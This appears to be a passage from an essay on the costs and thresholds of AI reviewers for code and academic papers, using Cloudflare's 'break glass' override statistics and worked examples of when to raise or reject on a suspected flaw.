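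Cloudflare's reviewer blocks merges, but developers can override it by commenting "break glass". They did so 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of 48,095 proposed changes. Most changes probably weren't blocked, so the override rate among blocked changes was higher. The system made 7,425 critical findings that month. If each had blocked a different change, developers would have overridden about 4% of blocked changes. The rate would be higher if some changes had several critical findings. Overrides are also a poor measure of false alarms, because some were probably for urgent fixes and developers can dismiss a finding without an override by replying "won't fix".

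Besides blocking a change, an AI reviewer may also be able to approve one without a person looking at it. This affects $B$, which is what the team saves when the AI reviewer raises a flaw, compared with not raising it. Raising a severe bug saves 600 minutes if no human reviews the change, but only 300 on average if a human reviewer would have caught half of such bugs anyway. The AI reviewer should therefore report more when there is no human review. Yang and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports merging without human review only for narrow changes with little at stake.

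For papers, the costs are larger and fall on different people. Suppose it takes an hour to check a possible fatal flaw, wrongly rejecting a paper costs its authors 100 hours, and keeping an invalid paper out of the literature saves other researchers 200. The threshold for rejecting the paper is then

$$\frac{1 + 100}{200 + 100} = 34\%$$

If the reviewer instead tells the authors privately before they submit, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to only 10 lost minutes beyond the time spent checking it, the threshold for raising a flaw is 0.6%.

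A decision to reject should depend on the chance that the flaw is fatal. This is much lower than the chance that the criticism is correct, because most correct criticisms only call for a revision. If a criticism is doubtful, an editor can usually have someone check it before deciding. In this example, the check takes one hour, while deciding without it risks 100 hours.
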